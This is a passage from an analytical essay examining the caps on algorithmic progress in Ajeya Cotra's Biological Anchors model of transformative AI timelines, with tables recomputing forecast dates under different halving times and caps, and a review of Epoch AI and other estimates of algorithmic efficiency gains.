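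Researchers can also avoid most of the long examples by training mainly on short tasks and using only a small amount of data from the long task, as Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* explains. Language models already learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and then train on human feedback, which arguably has a longer horizon. Multiplying all the training by the horizon of the final task would therefore overestimate the compute required. Epoch tentatively concludes that horizon lengths cannot in practice be used to estimate the compute needed to train TAI, because of these shortcuts and because the lengths are hard to measure, but it describes the evidence as weak.

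If a model still needs the same number of examples, but only one in 10,000 has to last a year and the rest can be short, training takes about 1e34 FLOP. This is 4 OOM below the long horizon median and equal to Cotra's floor. If only one in a million has to be long, training takes about 1e32 FLOP, a saving of 6 OOM. If none has to be long, the requirement falls to the short horizon median, a saving of 7 OOM, and all the progress that Cotra allows for short-horizon training would add to that. Cotra's cap of 4 OOM is therefore plausible if a small but significant share of long examples is unavoidable, but too low if researchers can replace nearly all of them.

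Whether a method for training a model mostly on short tasks belongs under the short horizon anchor or counts as progress under the long one depends on when the method became available. If it already worked in 2020, the 2020 requirement was lower than 1e38 FLOP, and the forecaster should give more weight to the short horizon. If researchers develop it later, it reduces a requirement that was that high in 2020, and the cap should be large enough to include it. A forecaster who leaves such methods out of both the horizon weights and the cap overestimates the compute needed for TAI, and one who includes the same method in both counts the reduction twice.

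### Equal caps for lifetime and short horizon

Cotra's caps do not always follow her own rule. The lifetime and short horizon anchors both have a cap of 2 OOM, although their medians are 3 OOM apart. Rounding does not explain this, because at the average rate of 0.23 OOM of cap per OOM of requirement, the short horizon cap would be about 2.7, which rounds to 3. From the short horizon anchor upwards, the caps grow somewhat faster than that average, by 3 OOM over a span of 10 OOM.

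The size of the requirements suggests that the short horizon anchor should have more room for improvement than the lifetime anchor, but the amount of known inefficiency included in each suggests the opposite. The lifetime anchor includes about 3 OOM for the inefficiency of 2020 learning methods, which is more than its entire cap. The short horizon anchor has no such adjustment, although it does assume a model that takes ten times as much computation to run as the brain.

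### The claim that progress would also be slower

Cotra applies her separate claim about difficulty by using longer halving times for the anchors with low requirements. Some evidence supports the direction of this difference. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differed by an order of magnitude between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements. The totals from Gundlach and colleagues imply that between 2012 and 2023, the computation required halved about every two and a half years at 1e16 FLOP and about every eleven months at 1.3e22 FLOP.

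The size of the difference is again hard to justify. Cotra's halving time is 3 years at both 1e31 and 3e33 FLOP, drops to 2 years at 3e34, and stays there for another 6.5 orders of magnitude. Hadshar did not try to derive separate halving times from the tournament forecasts, partly because Cotra's method was not very transparent.

On a logistic curve, progress slows as it approaches the cap, so a small cap already causes an early slowdown. If the halving time is also longer because algorithms are close to their limit, Cotra has counted that closeness twice.

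One of Cotra's other arguments, taken alone, favours the opposite order. She expected slow progress on TAI partly because nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could improve its training efficiency only indirectly. This problem should be smallest under the lifetime anchor, because models close to TAI would appear early and work on making their training more efficient would carry over most directly to TAI itself. The argument would therefore give the lifetime anchor the shortest halving time of the six, but Cotra gave it the longest.

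## What the human brain shows about how far training costs could fall

In 2020, the human brain was the only known system with the abilities that a transformative model would need, and it acquires them with relatively little computation. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in the 1e9 seconds from birth to age 32. That is only ten times the computation that trained AlphaStar, and it is lower than every floor in Cotra's model. If a brain can learn so much with 1e24 FLOP, better algorithms might reduce training computation much further than her caps allow. Whether they can depends largely on how much of the work evolution had done before the brain began to learn.

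### From 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP

The lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP is ten thousand times the brain's figure. Cotra first multiplied the brain's figure by about 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 1e27. (Epoch AI's guide presents 1e27 as if it came straight from the brain's speed.) She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 1e28.

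Cotra gave four reasons for the factor of 1,000. First, the models of 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was transformative. Second, larger models need more training examples, so a model that takes ten times as much computation to run takes about a hundred times as much to train. Third, a brief comparison by Paul Christiano found that human technologies tended to use 1 to 3 OOM more energy than their natural counterparts but to cost 3 to 5 OOM more to make, and she thought that training a model was more like making a technology than running one. Fourth, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and the physical world, which researchers would have to build into a model by trial and error or the model would have to learn.

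Of these reasons, only Christiano's comparison suggests that training might always take more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime. If models stay 3 to 5 OOM behind the brain, training will never take less than 1e27 FLOP, and even the lifetime floor of 1e26 is too low. But the comparison was brief and concerned other technologies, and engineers might still close a gap that they have not closed so far. The other three reasons describe problems that better algorithms might solve.

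The step from 1e27 to 1e28 makes a small cap harder to defend. The lack of a transformative model in 2020 suggests that the algorithms of 2020 were worse than Cotra had first assumed, not that the brain uses more computation. So under the lifetime anchor, the gap between those algorithms and the brain grew from 3 OOM to 4, and her cap covers half of the larger gap.

### The brain as an existence proof

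The table compares each floor with the brain's figure and gives the cap that would bring the 2020 median down to 1e24 FLOP.

| Anchor | Floor (FLOP) | Floor as a multiple of 1e24 FLOP | Cotra's cap (OOM) | Cap needed to reach 1e24 FLOP (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e26 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Short horizon network | 3e29 | 300,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Genome | 3e30 | 3 million | 3 | 9.5 |
| Medium horizon network | 3e31 | 30 million | 3 | 10.5 |
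| Long horizon network | 1e34 | 10 billion | 4 | 14 |
| Evolution | 1e36 | 1 trillion | 5 | 17 |

The argument that the caps are too small starts from the fact that people learn to do everything a transformative model would need to do, and their brains use about 1e24 FLOP to learn it. A learning method that efficient is therefore possible, so the limit on algorithmic progress must lie at or below 1e24 FLOP. This holds under every anchor, because the brain would be just as efficient even if training with 2020 algorithms took 1e41 FLOP. The argument therefore leads to the common-floor rule, with the floor at 1e24 FLOP.

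The estimate of the brain's speed could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but such an error would not justify the caps. A faster brain would raise the lifetime requirement along with the brain's own figure, and the error would be much too small to close the gaps under the other anchors.

A better reply is that researchers may not find such a method by 2100, even if one is possible. Cotra thought it fairly unlikely that they could design a learning algorithm by hand that matched human efficiency. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network in the same simple way after every batch of examples, and decades of use had not made it dramatically more efficient with data. People, by contrast, can reason about what a piece of information means and change their minds accordingly. She expected researchers would have to train a model to learn in this way, a process called meta-learning,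 and her long horizon anchor shows how much computation that could take.

### What a child inherits

The main objection to the existence proof is that a child does not learn from scratch. In Cotra's account, hundreds of millions of generations of natural selection shaped the brain's layout, its development in childhood, what holds its attention, and the rules by which its connections change. On this view, 1e24 FLOP covers only the last stage, just as the compute used to fine-tune a language model leaves out the much larger amount used to pretrain it.

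Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, proposes a model of training with two stages, the first of which tunes the settings of the learning process over many lifetimes. If that stage took as much computation as evolution did, the second would add little to the total. By Cotra's estimate, all the nervous systems alive at any one time performed about 1e25 FLOP per second on average, so evolution performed a human lifetime's worth of computation every tenth of a second.

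Those who think inheritance matters less can point to the small size of the genome. It holds 7.5e8 bytes, or 6e9 bits, while the brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, that would be less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses. A child's genes therefore cannot specify most of the connections in an adult brain. They can only supply compact rules for growing a brain and for learning, so much of the remaining information has to come from experience.

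GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At roughly four bytes each, they contain over a thousand times as much raw data as the genome. If children inherited mostly ordinary facts about the world, a model could probably make up for lacking them by learning a little more. Cotra noted that machine learning had made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution had used to produce them.

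But information can be short and still be hard to find. A 32-byte encryption key fits on one line, yet guessing it could take more computation than evolution performed. The genome anchor gives some idea of how much this matters. It has few parameters to find, but its median is still 9.5 OOM above a single lifetime's computation, because each test of those parameters takes years of experience.

Cotra also had some evidence against the idea that a small genome makes good learners cheap to train. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If genome size determined how many examples were necessary, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does would have cost $2 million to $3 million in 2020, rather than the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network. Many researchers could have afforded that, but none had produced such a model. This is evidence against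 the genome anchor as a description of 2020, but weaker evidence against large savings later. The lower cost estimate might still have been right, because nobody in 2020 knew how to build a capable network with so few parameters and so much computation.

### How expensive the inheritance would have to be

Suppose that training takes one lifetime's worth of computation, plus the computation needed to reproduce what evolution supplied. A floor of 1e26 FLOP then leaves 99 lifetimes' worth for the second part, the medium horizon floor leaves about 30 million, and the evolution floor leaves a trillion. Epoch AI estimates that around 100 billion people have ever lived, so under the evolution anchor, even the best algorithms of 2100 would need ten times as much computation as all of those people would perform if each lived to 32.

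These floors are limits on what is possible only if no method could reproduce the inheritance with less compute. They can still hold as forecasts if such a method exists but researchers don't find it this century. A critic of the floors has to assume that researchers can arrive at what evolution produced without repeating most of its search.

Researchers might do this by studying the brain, by reasoning about learning, or by running many small experiments. If they succeeded, the model would no longer count most of the computation, because its training requirement covers one training run and not the research that led to the run's design. Evolution had no such researchers, so it had to test every improvement by letting animals live and die.

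How plausible each view is depends on the anchor. The lifetime anchor already assumes that a human lifetime is a reasonable guide to how much compute training takes, and Cotra allowed that on this hypothesis it might be "relatively trivial" to give a model what babies are born with. That makes it hard to argue that supplying this inheritance must always take 99 lifetimes of compute. The appeal to inheritance is much stronger under the evolution anchor, which assumes that human designs had done very little to reduce the compute needed for evolution's search, so researchers would have shown little ability to find shortcuts. The brain is therefore better evidence against the lifetime cap, where the gap is only 2 OOM, than against the evolution cap, where it is 12 OOM.

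### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that it is a mistake to treat the brain as the standard for efficient learning, as the argument so far has done. He imagines conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards who used the computation in brains or in evolution to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing useful about one from the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing power only because people know less about how brains use computation.

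Yudkowsky still regards the brain as proof that the problem is solvable, but he is confident that an AI could do the same work with far fewer operations. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, with rare exceptions, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip could often do in sequence with fewer operations. Neurons are also noisy, so they need more operations to calculate exactly. General intelligence evolved recently, so evolution has had little time to refine it. He estimates that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as theoretically possible.

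He was writing about running a mind, not training one. If the brain learns as inefficiently as he thinks it runs, the minimum training compute would be below 1e22 FLOP, more than 4 OOM under the lifetime floor. He pictures an even more extreme limit, in which a textbook from the future explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer performed very roughly 1e8 operations per second, about a ten-millionth of Cotra's figure for the brain.

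Yudkowsky offers readers who insist on biological anchors a compromise that he does not much believe in himself. They could picture the training compute requirement falling over time from the amount evolution used towards the amount needed to run one brain, as people learn more about how to build minds. He thinks gradient descent had already lowered it by about 10 OOM. Even if the lower end is the compute needed to run a brain for a whole lifetime, the medium horizon median is still 10.5 OOM above it, and Cotra's cap stops the fall after 3 OOM.

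His deeper complaint is that AI progresses by replacing methods, which a steady rate of improvement describes poorly. He reckons that if the computation needed for a given result halved every two to three years, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 techniques should then have been able to match any 2021 system with 50 times as much computation, which he finds absurd. In 2006, very deep networks could not be trained successfully, and there was no standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. The team that won the 2007 annual award in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because training one huge model was not a useful option.

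This is a more serious problem for a cap than for a halving time. A cap is a ratio of the computation a task requires with old methods to the computation it requires with new ones. If the old methods could not do the task with any realistic amount of computation, the ratio is enormous or meaningless, and no cap of a few OOM can describe the change.

Cotra avoids this in her anchors by assuming that 2020 methods would work at some finite scale. For the 10% of cases in which the requirement exceeds all six anchors, she assumed that nobody would develop TAI this century, which she called somewhat conservative. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and that researchers would then find something else. If 2020 methods failed that way, her model would count it as no TAI before 2100, however good the next method was.

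### Karnofsky's defence of the estimates as bounds

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism targets a claim Cotra never made, that TAI will come from the methods of 2020. Her report estimates when one expensive route will become affordable, on the reasoning that by then somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that TAI will almost certainly not arrive in the way the model describes, and that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the huge training runs unnecessary. He takes a rough bound from the estimates: he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060 and significantly surprised if it had not by 2100.

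He also doubts that AI in the coming decades will use software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, though he does not deny that this is possible. Deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and he suspects that AI research changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. These are reasonable doubts about exceeding the brain's efficiency, but they do not support a lifetime floor that keeps training 100 times less efficient than the brain.

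Some small caps make sense if the model is only a bound. A forecaster who wants a date by which TAI should be affordable, even if research goes slowly, should count only savings that seem fairly safe to assume. A cap of 2 or 3 OOM is then a cautious allowance for progress, even if much larger savings are possible. The danger is that the cap might be too large. Karnofsky wrote that by 2100 it would be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history. In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware and larger budgets alone fall about 5 OOM short of that, so his claim depends on algorithmic progress reaching the evolution anchor's whole cap.

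However, in a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes, Cotra also recommends reading the probabilities as "a rough central estimate" of when TAI will be developed. A central estimate needs a cap in the middle of the plausible range. A deliberately cautious cap, which would suit a bound, would make the forecast too late unless something else offset it.

Events since then have favoured Karnofsky on the narrower question of whether deep learning would soon be replaced. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander finds that, as of 2026, there had been no paradigm shift of the size Yudkowsky had in mind. The biggest change he identifies after 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question, but he does not think it qualifies. He still credits Yudkowsky with sound reasoning about dates, because Yudkowsky had argued that TAI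 would come early if either deep learning succeeded quickly or a new method replaced it.

This record is weak evidence for a permanent cap. Six years without a new paradigm is a short time compared with the forecast's 80 years. Karnofsky points out that 80 years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote, and he cites this as a reason to expect new approaches to AI algorithms by 2100. Yet Cotra's model includes no gains from any new approach that researchers find after about 2053.

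## When a cap changes the forecast date

A cap delays the forecast only if algorithmic progress reaches it before the training requirement becomes affordable. If a project can afford the training run before then, a larger cap would not bring the date forward. Cotra's smallest caps belong to the anchors with the lowest requirements, which become affordable soonest, so the size of a cap is a poor guide to how much it delays the forecast.

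### Dates with and without the caps

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows which caps change the forecast date. It uses only the median of each anchor, and growth stops abruptly at each ceiling. It starts in 2025, when a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP and a project can afford 4e26 FLOP. From there it follows Cotra's trends in spending, economic growth and hardware prices, with a hardware ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar. Algorithms improve from 2020 at the pace Cotra chose for each anchor.

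Under the medium horizon anchor, algorithmic progress reaches its cap of 3 orders of magnitude at the end of 2039. The requirement has by then fallen to 3e31 FLOP, about seven times the 4e30 FLOP a project can afford. If algorithms kept improving, this gap would close in two years. With the cap, only cheaper hardware and larger budgets can close it, and spending reaches its own ceiling of about $400 billion in 2042. The requirement becomes affordable only in late 2043.

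The table gives the same calculation for all six anchors. The last column is the algorithmic progress between 2020 and the date in the previous column. The cap binds when that progress is larger than the cap.

| Anchor | Cap (OOM) | Affordable with the cap | Affordable without the cap | Progress by the date without the cap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 2028 | 2028 | 0.7 |
| Short horizon network | 2 | 2035 | 2035 | 1.6 |
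| Genome | 3 | 2042 | 2042 | 2.2 |
| Medium horizon network | 3 | 2044 | 2042 | 3.3 |
| Long horizon network | 4 | 2063 | 2054 | 5.1 |
| Evolution | 5 | 2078 | 2065 | 6.7 |

The tightest caps do not affect the forecast dates. The lifetime anchor's date would still be 2028 if its cap were less than one order of magnitude. Even if the human brain shows that algorithms could improve further, raising the cap would not change that date.

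The largest caps cause the longest delays because algorithmic progress reaches them when little else is improving quickly. Once spending has reached its ceiling, cheaper hardware and a growing economy raise affordable computation tenfold every 7.5 years. Algorithms that halve the required computation every two years contribute another tenfold every 6.6 years, so losing them more than halves the speed at which the gap between required and affordable computation closes. Progress reaches the long horizon cap in 2047, when the requirement is still about 140 times too high, and closing the gap takes 16 years instead of seven and a half. It reaches the evolution cap in 2053, when the requirement is about 1,800 times too high, and closing the gap takes 24 years instead of eleven and a half.

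Even where a cap does not change an anchor's median date, it can delay the later dates that the anchor allows. The short horizon cap starts to bind if the 2020 requirement is above about 4e32 FLOP, which is only 1.6 OOM above the anchor's median and well within its distribution. The threshold is 2e35 FLOP for the genome anchor, 3e33 for the lifetime anchor, and 4e33 for the medium horizon anchor, which is a little below that anchor's median.

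The caps also lower the probability that TAI is affordable by 2100. A project in 2100 could afford about 2e36 FLOP. With a cap of 4 OOM, that is enough for any long horizon requirement up to 2e40, which is 2.3 OOM above the median. Without the cap, it would be enough for requirements up to about 2e48, nearly the whole distribution. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes a passage in which Cotra expected the model to underestimate the chance of TAI by dates such as 2075. Caps that are too small add to that underestimate.

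Gradual caps, which are closer to the curves Cotra used, cause longer delays than abrupt ones. If algorithmic progress follows the upper half of a logistic curve, the medium horizon date moves from 2044 to about 2047, the long horizon date from 2063 to 2065, and the evolution date from 2078 to 2087. The dates for the other three anchors move by less than two years. The general pattern stays the same, though the delay to the medium horizon date grows from about two years to five.

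### Where the evolution cap meets the hardware ceiling

The evolution date is much less stable than the others. With the cap, the requirement becomes affordable about half a year before hardware reaches its ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar. Once hardware reaches that ceiling, only economic growth raises the computation a project can afford, by 3% a year, so a tenfold increase takes 78 years. A small change that pushes the date past that point can therefore delay it by decades.

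If the hardware ceiling were 5e23 FLOP per dollar instead of 1e24, the evolution date would move from 2078 to 2096. If prices fell by exactly 6 OOM after 2025, the ceiling would be 4e23 and the date would be about 2104, after the forecast period ends. Halving the starting value of 4e17 but keeping the ceiling at 1e24 would delay the date by only two years.

The size of the cap has an equally lopsided effect. Raising the cap from 5 to 5.5 OOM of algorithmic progress would make the evolution requirement affordable four years earlier, in 2074. Lowering it to 4.5 OOM would delay that date by 34 years, to about 2112. Cotra's argument for the cap is not precise enough to distinguish 4.5 from 5.5.

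The exact size of the evolution cap matters less to a forecaster who, like Cotra, expects hardware to eventually pass its ceiling. If hardware kept improving at the same pace, a cap of 4.5 OOM would delay the evolution date by only about four years. The large delays arise because two ceilings, both rough estimates, happen to take effect together.

### A faster pace under the same caps

At the halving times Cotra assumed, a given amount of computation achieves 1.22 to 1.41 times as much each year as the year before. Later estimates are closer to threefold a year, which is a halving time of seven and a half months. The next table applies a threefold annual gain, starting in 2020, to all six anchors, first with Cotra's caps and then without them.

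| Anchor | Cotra's pace, with caps | Threefold a year, with caps | Threefold a year, without caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2025 or earlier | 2025 or earlier |
| Short horizon network | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2039 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon network | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon network | 2063 | 2063 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2041 |

With the caps in place, the medium horizon, long horizon and evolution dates do not move at all. Algorithms reach the caps between 2026 and 2031 instead of between 2040 and 2053, but the floors are the same, and a project still has to wait until it can afford them. However fast algorithms improve, the medium horizon requirement cannot become affordable before late 2043. The genome date moves by three years and the short horizon date by less than two. (With 3e29 FLOP as the short horizon floor, the rounded figure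 Cotra gave, that date would hardly move either.)

For the medium horizon anchor, removing the caps while keeping Cotra's pace brings the forecast date forward only from 2044 to 2042, as the first table showed. A faster pace with the caps still in place leaves the date at 2044. Making both changes brings it forward by about twelve years, to 2032, because the caps no longer cut the faster progress short.

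Doubling Cotra's caps would give almost the same dates as removing them. At a threefold gain per year, the dates in the last column require about 5.9 OOM of progress for the medium horizon anchor, 8.1 for the long horizon anchor and 10 for the evolution anchor. Smaller increases also bring the dates forward. For the medium horizon anchor, raising the cap from 3 OOM to 4 gives a date of 2039, and raising it to 5 gives 2036.

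### Whether the pace was the main error

These results bear on Scott Alexander's view that the forecast was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he argues that correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared a later model's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured growth of 3.6-fold a year in the physical computation used in training and 3.0-fold a year in algorithmic efficiency. The product is growth of 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, which is physical computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give growth of about 2.6-fold a year under the medium horizon anchor.

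The medium horizon anchor is a fair test of Alexander's diagnosis because he considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible case, and he finds that keeping only that anchor barely changes the forecast. In the simplified model, the anchor's date stays at 2044 if only the halving time is corrected, but moves to 2032 if the cap is corrected too. His diagnosis therefore fits much better if "algorithmic progress" covers the caps as well as the halving times. In that case, the main error was a combination of long halving times and low caps, and correcting only one of them would have left most of the error in place.

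Alexander names growth in computation as another input that needed correcting. While the caps remain, faster growth in spending would not make the forecast date earlier, because under Cotra's assumptions spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP before the medium horizon requirement becomes affordable. Reaching that ceiling in 2031 instead of 2042 would not change the 2044 date, but a faster fall in hardware prices would bring it forward.

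Cotra's full model uses whole distributions of compute requirements, so a faster pace does help with requirements in the lower part of each distribution, which become affordable before algorithms reach the cap at her pace. But the help is limited. For a medium horizon requirement of 3e32 FLOP, a hundredth of the median, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year with the cap in place brings the date forward from 2037 to about 2036. A faster pace helps more with requirements low enough to be affordable almost immediately, but Cotra gave those little probability.

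Crox's result does not settle the question, because he recalculated a different model. Tom Davidson published that model in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. In it, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the model sets its own limit on software progress. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But Epoch's faster trends alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also lowering the effective compute needed for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32. He based that change on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The reduction, nearly 4 OOM, is larger than the cap on most of Cotra's anchors.

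A reader commenting on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective raised another doubt about the diagnosis. The reader suggested that social pressure might have shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that if so, she would have responded to a better estimate of algorithmic progress by adjusting some other input until the date seemed reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing the rate of algorithmic progress, because only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its result the other way would have left the forecast far too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

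The arithmetic supports part of Alexander's reply. At the unadjusted rate from image recognition, with algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months, the medium horizon date would be about 2039 without a cap and 2044 with one, so even that rate was too slow to produce a date near 2030. But the reader is right that Cotra chose other inputs too, including the caps. No study constrained their size, and at a realistic pace of progress they affect the date more than the pace does. This is not evidence that she chose them to get a particular answer. At the pace she assumed, removing every cap would have moved the medium horizon date by only two years, so she had little reason to notice how much they could matter.

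### Why tests of the pace found little effect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's rerun of Cotra's model, a halving time of 2.7 years for algorithmic progress gave almost the same results as one of 1.6 years, which appears to support the view that algorithmic progress hardly matters. Hadshar reports that replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median inputs lowered the probability that the computation for TAI would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%, and by 2100 from about 78% to 60%. The forecasts of spending growth contributed most to the drop, followed by those of hardware prices. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, spending to double only every 8.4 years, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years.

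The rerun kept all six of Cotra's caps, which is why the halving time made so little difference. With the superforecasters' inputs, affordable computation grows tenfold only about every nine years, so algorithmic progress reaches the caps long before most of the requirements become affordable. In the simplified model, the short horizon date is 2058, the genome date 2072 and the medium horizon date 2081 with either halving time. The long horizon and evolution requirements remain unaffordable until after 2100 in both cases. Only the lifetime date changes, by about four years, and that anchor has a weight of 5%.

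Without the caps, changing the halving time in the same test would have moved the medium horizon date by more than a decade. The date would be about 2052 if the requirement halved every 1.6 years and 2064 if it halved every 2.7 years, both far earlier than 2081. Hadshar's check tests whether the results depend on an adjustment for narrow benchmarks, given everything else in Cotra's model. It is not evidence that algorithmic progress is unimportant to the arrival of TAI.

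The rerun is also a poor guide because it assumes slow growth in spending. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters made their forecasts of the largest training run in 2022, for a date only two years away, and that Epoch AI's estimates had already proved them wrong by 2023. Faster spending brings the requirements within reach sooner, which leaves less time for algorithmic progress to reach its caps. At Cotra's own rates of spending, the lifetime, short horizon and genome caps do not bind at the median, but the superforecasters' inputs make the short horizon and genome caps bind as well.

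*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, as arguing that Cotra's model was overconfident. He objected that it treated algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation as "static singular values" when they should be distributions that change over time. Alexander thinks distributions might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified these inputs as crucial and left more room for very early dates.

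The range of forecast dates depends on which inputs are treated as uncertain. If the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain but the medium horizon cap stays at 3 OOM, every possible pace gives a median-based date of late 2043 or later. If the cap is uncertain but the pace stays at one halving every two years, no date is earlier than 2042. Someone who varied one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Dates in the early 2030s appear only when both inputs vary together.

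The effect of the pace of algorithmic progress is hard to isolate in Hobbhahn's 2022 version of the model, because he changed other assumptions too. With a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, he obtained a median date of 2036. But he also expected a transformative model to take about a thirtieth as much computation to run as Cotra had assumed, and he moved weight away from the genome and evolution anchors. If the number of parameters shrinks in proportion, the smaller model alone cuts training computation by a factor of about 500. That would bring the medium horizon date forward to about 2035 even with Cotra's pace and cap, because training would become affordable before algorithmic progress reached the cap.

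The distributions for the pace of algorithmic progress and its cap should not be independent, because several years of rapid progress are evidence against a low cap. At a threefold gain per year from 2020, algorithmic progress would have reached the 2 OOM cap for the lifetime and short horizon anchors in early 2024, and the 3 OOM cap for the genome and medium horizon anchors in 2026. A forecaster who adopts this faster pace and keeps the caps has to believe that progress stops, or has already stopped, at those points.

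## Whether progress since 2020 has already used up the caps

If the lifetime anchor and its cap are both right, better algorithms will never cut the training compute required in 2020 by more than a factor of 100. Cotra expected that reduction to take decades. At the halving times she assumed, progress by the end of 2026 would be 0.6 orders of magnitude under the lifetime anchor, 0.7 under the short horizon and genome anchors, and about 1 under the other three, so most of every cap would remain unused.

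Most published estimates for language models are much faster. A common figure is a threefold gain per year, or 0.48 OOM.

| Cap (OOM) | Anchors | Years to use it up at threefold a year | Year reached | Slowest steady yearly gain that uses it up by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lifetime, short horizon | 4.2 | 2024 | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | Genome, medium horizon | 6.3 | 2026 | 2.7-fold |
| 4 | Long horizon | 8.4 | 2028 | 3.7-fold |
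| 5 | Evolution | 10.5 | 2030 | 5.2-fold |

The estimates fall on both sides of the thresholds in the last column. They also differ in what they measure, and some include gains that researchers had made by 2020.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how well each system predicted text, given its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months per halving, the compute needed would halve ten times between the start of 2020 and the end of 2026. That is a 1,024-fold gain, just enough to use up the medium horizon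 cap. The confidence interval implies a gain of 1.8 to 5.6 OOM over the same period, from just below the smallest cap to above the largest.

Ho returned to the question in a literature review for Epoch AI in February 2026. The central estimates he collected for the main training stage range from threefold to about twentyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives one of the higher estimates, sixfold, using its main method. His own best guess, which also covers post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He adds that he might give different numbers on another day.

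Even twofold gains each year would total 2.1 OOM over the seven years, slightly more than the two smallest caps. Tenfold gains would total 7 OOM, more than any cap, but Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, so projecting his figure back to 2020 would be a mistake. Threefold gains each year until the end of 2023 and tenfold gains after that would total 4.9 OOM.

These estimates are uncertain mainly because developers seldom publish how much compute they use, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. The statistical methods also have problems. Ho concedes that one of his papers treated all companies as having equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

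Unlike most of the other estimates, one comparison in Ho's review starts at almost exactly the same point as Cotra's caps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to infer a gain of two- to fivefold a year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOM over the five years between the two models. The result rests on a single test.

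### Catch-up and frontier progress

The fastest estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce something that already exists. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a composite of benchmarks, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The weighted average across these lines was a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median was 16-fold. At 60-fold per year, developers would use up the evolution anchor's cap in less than three years.

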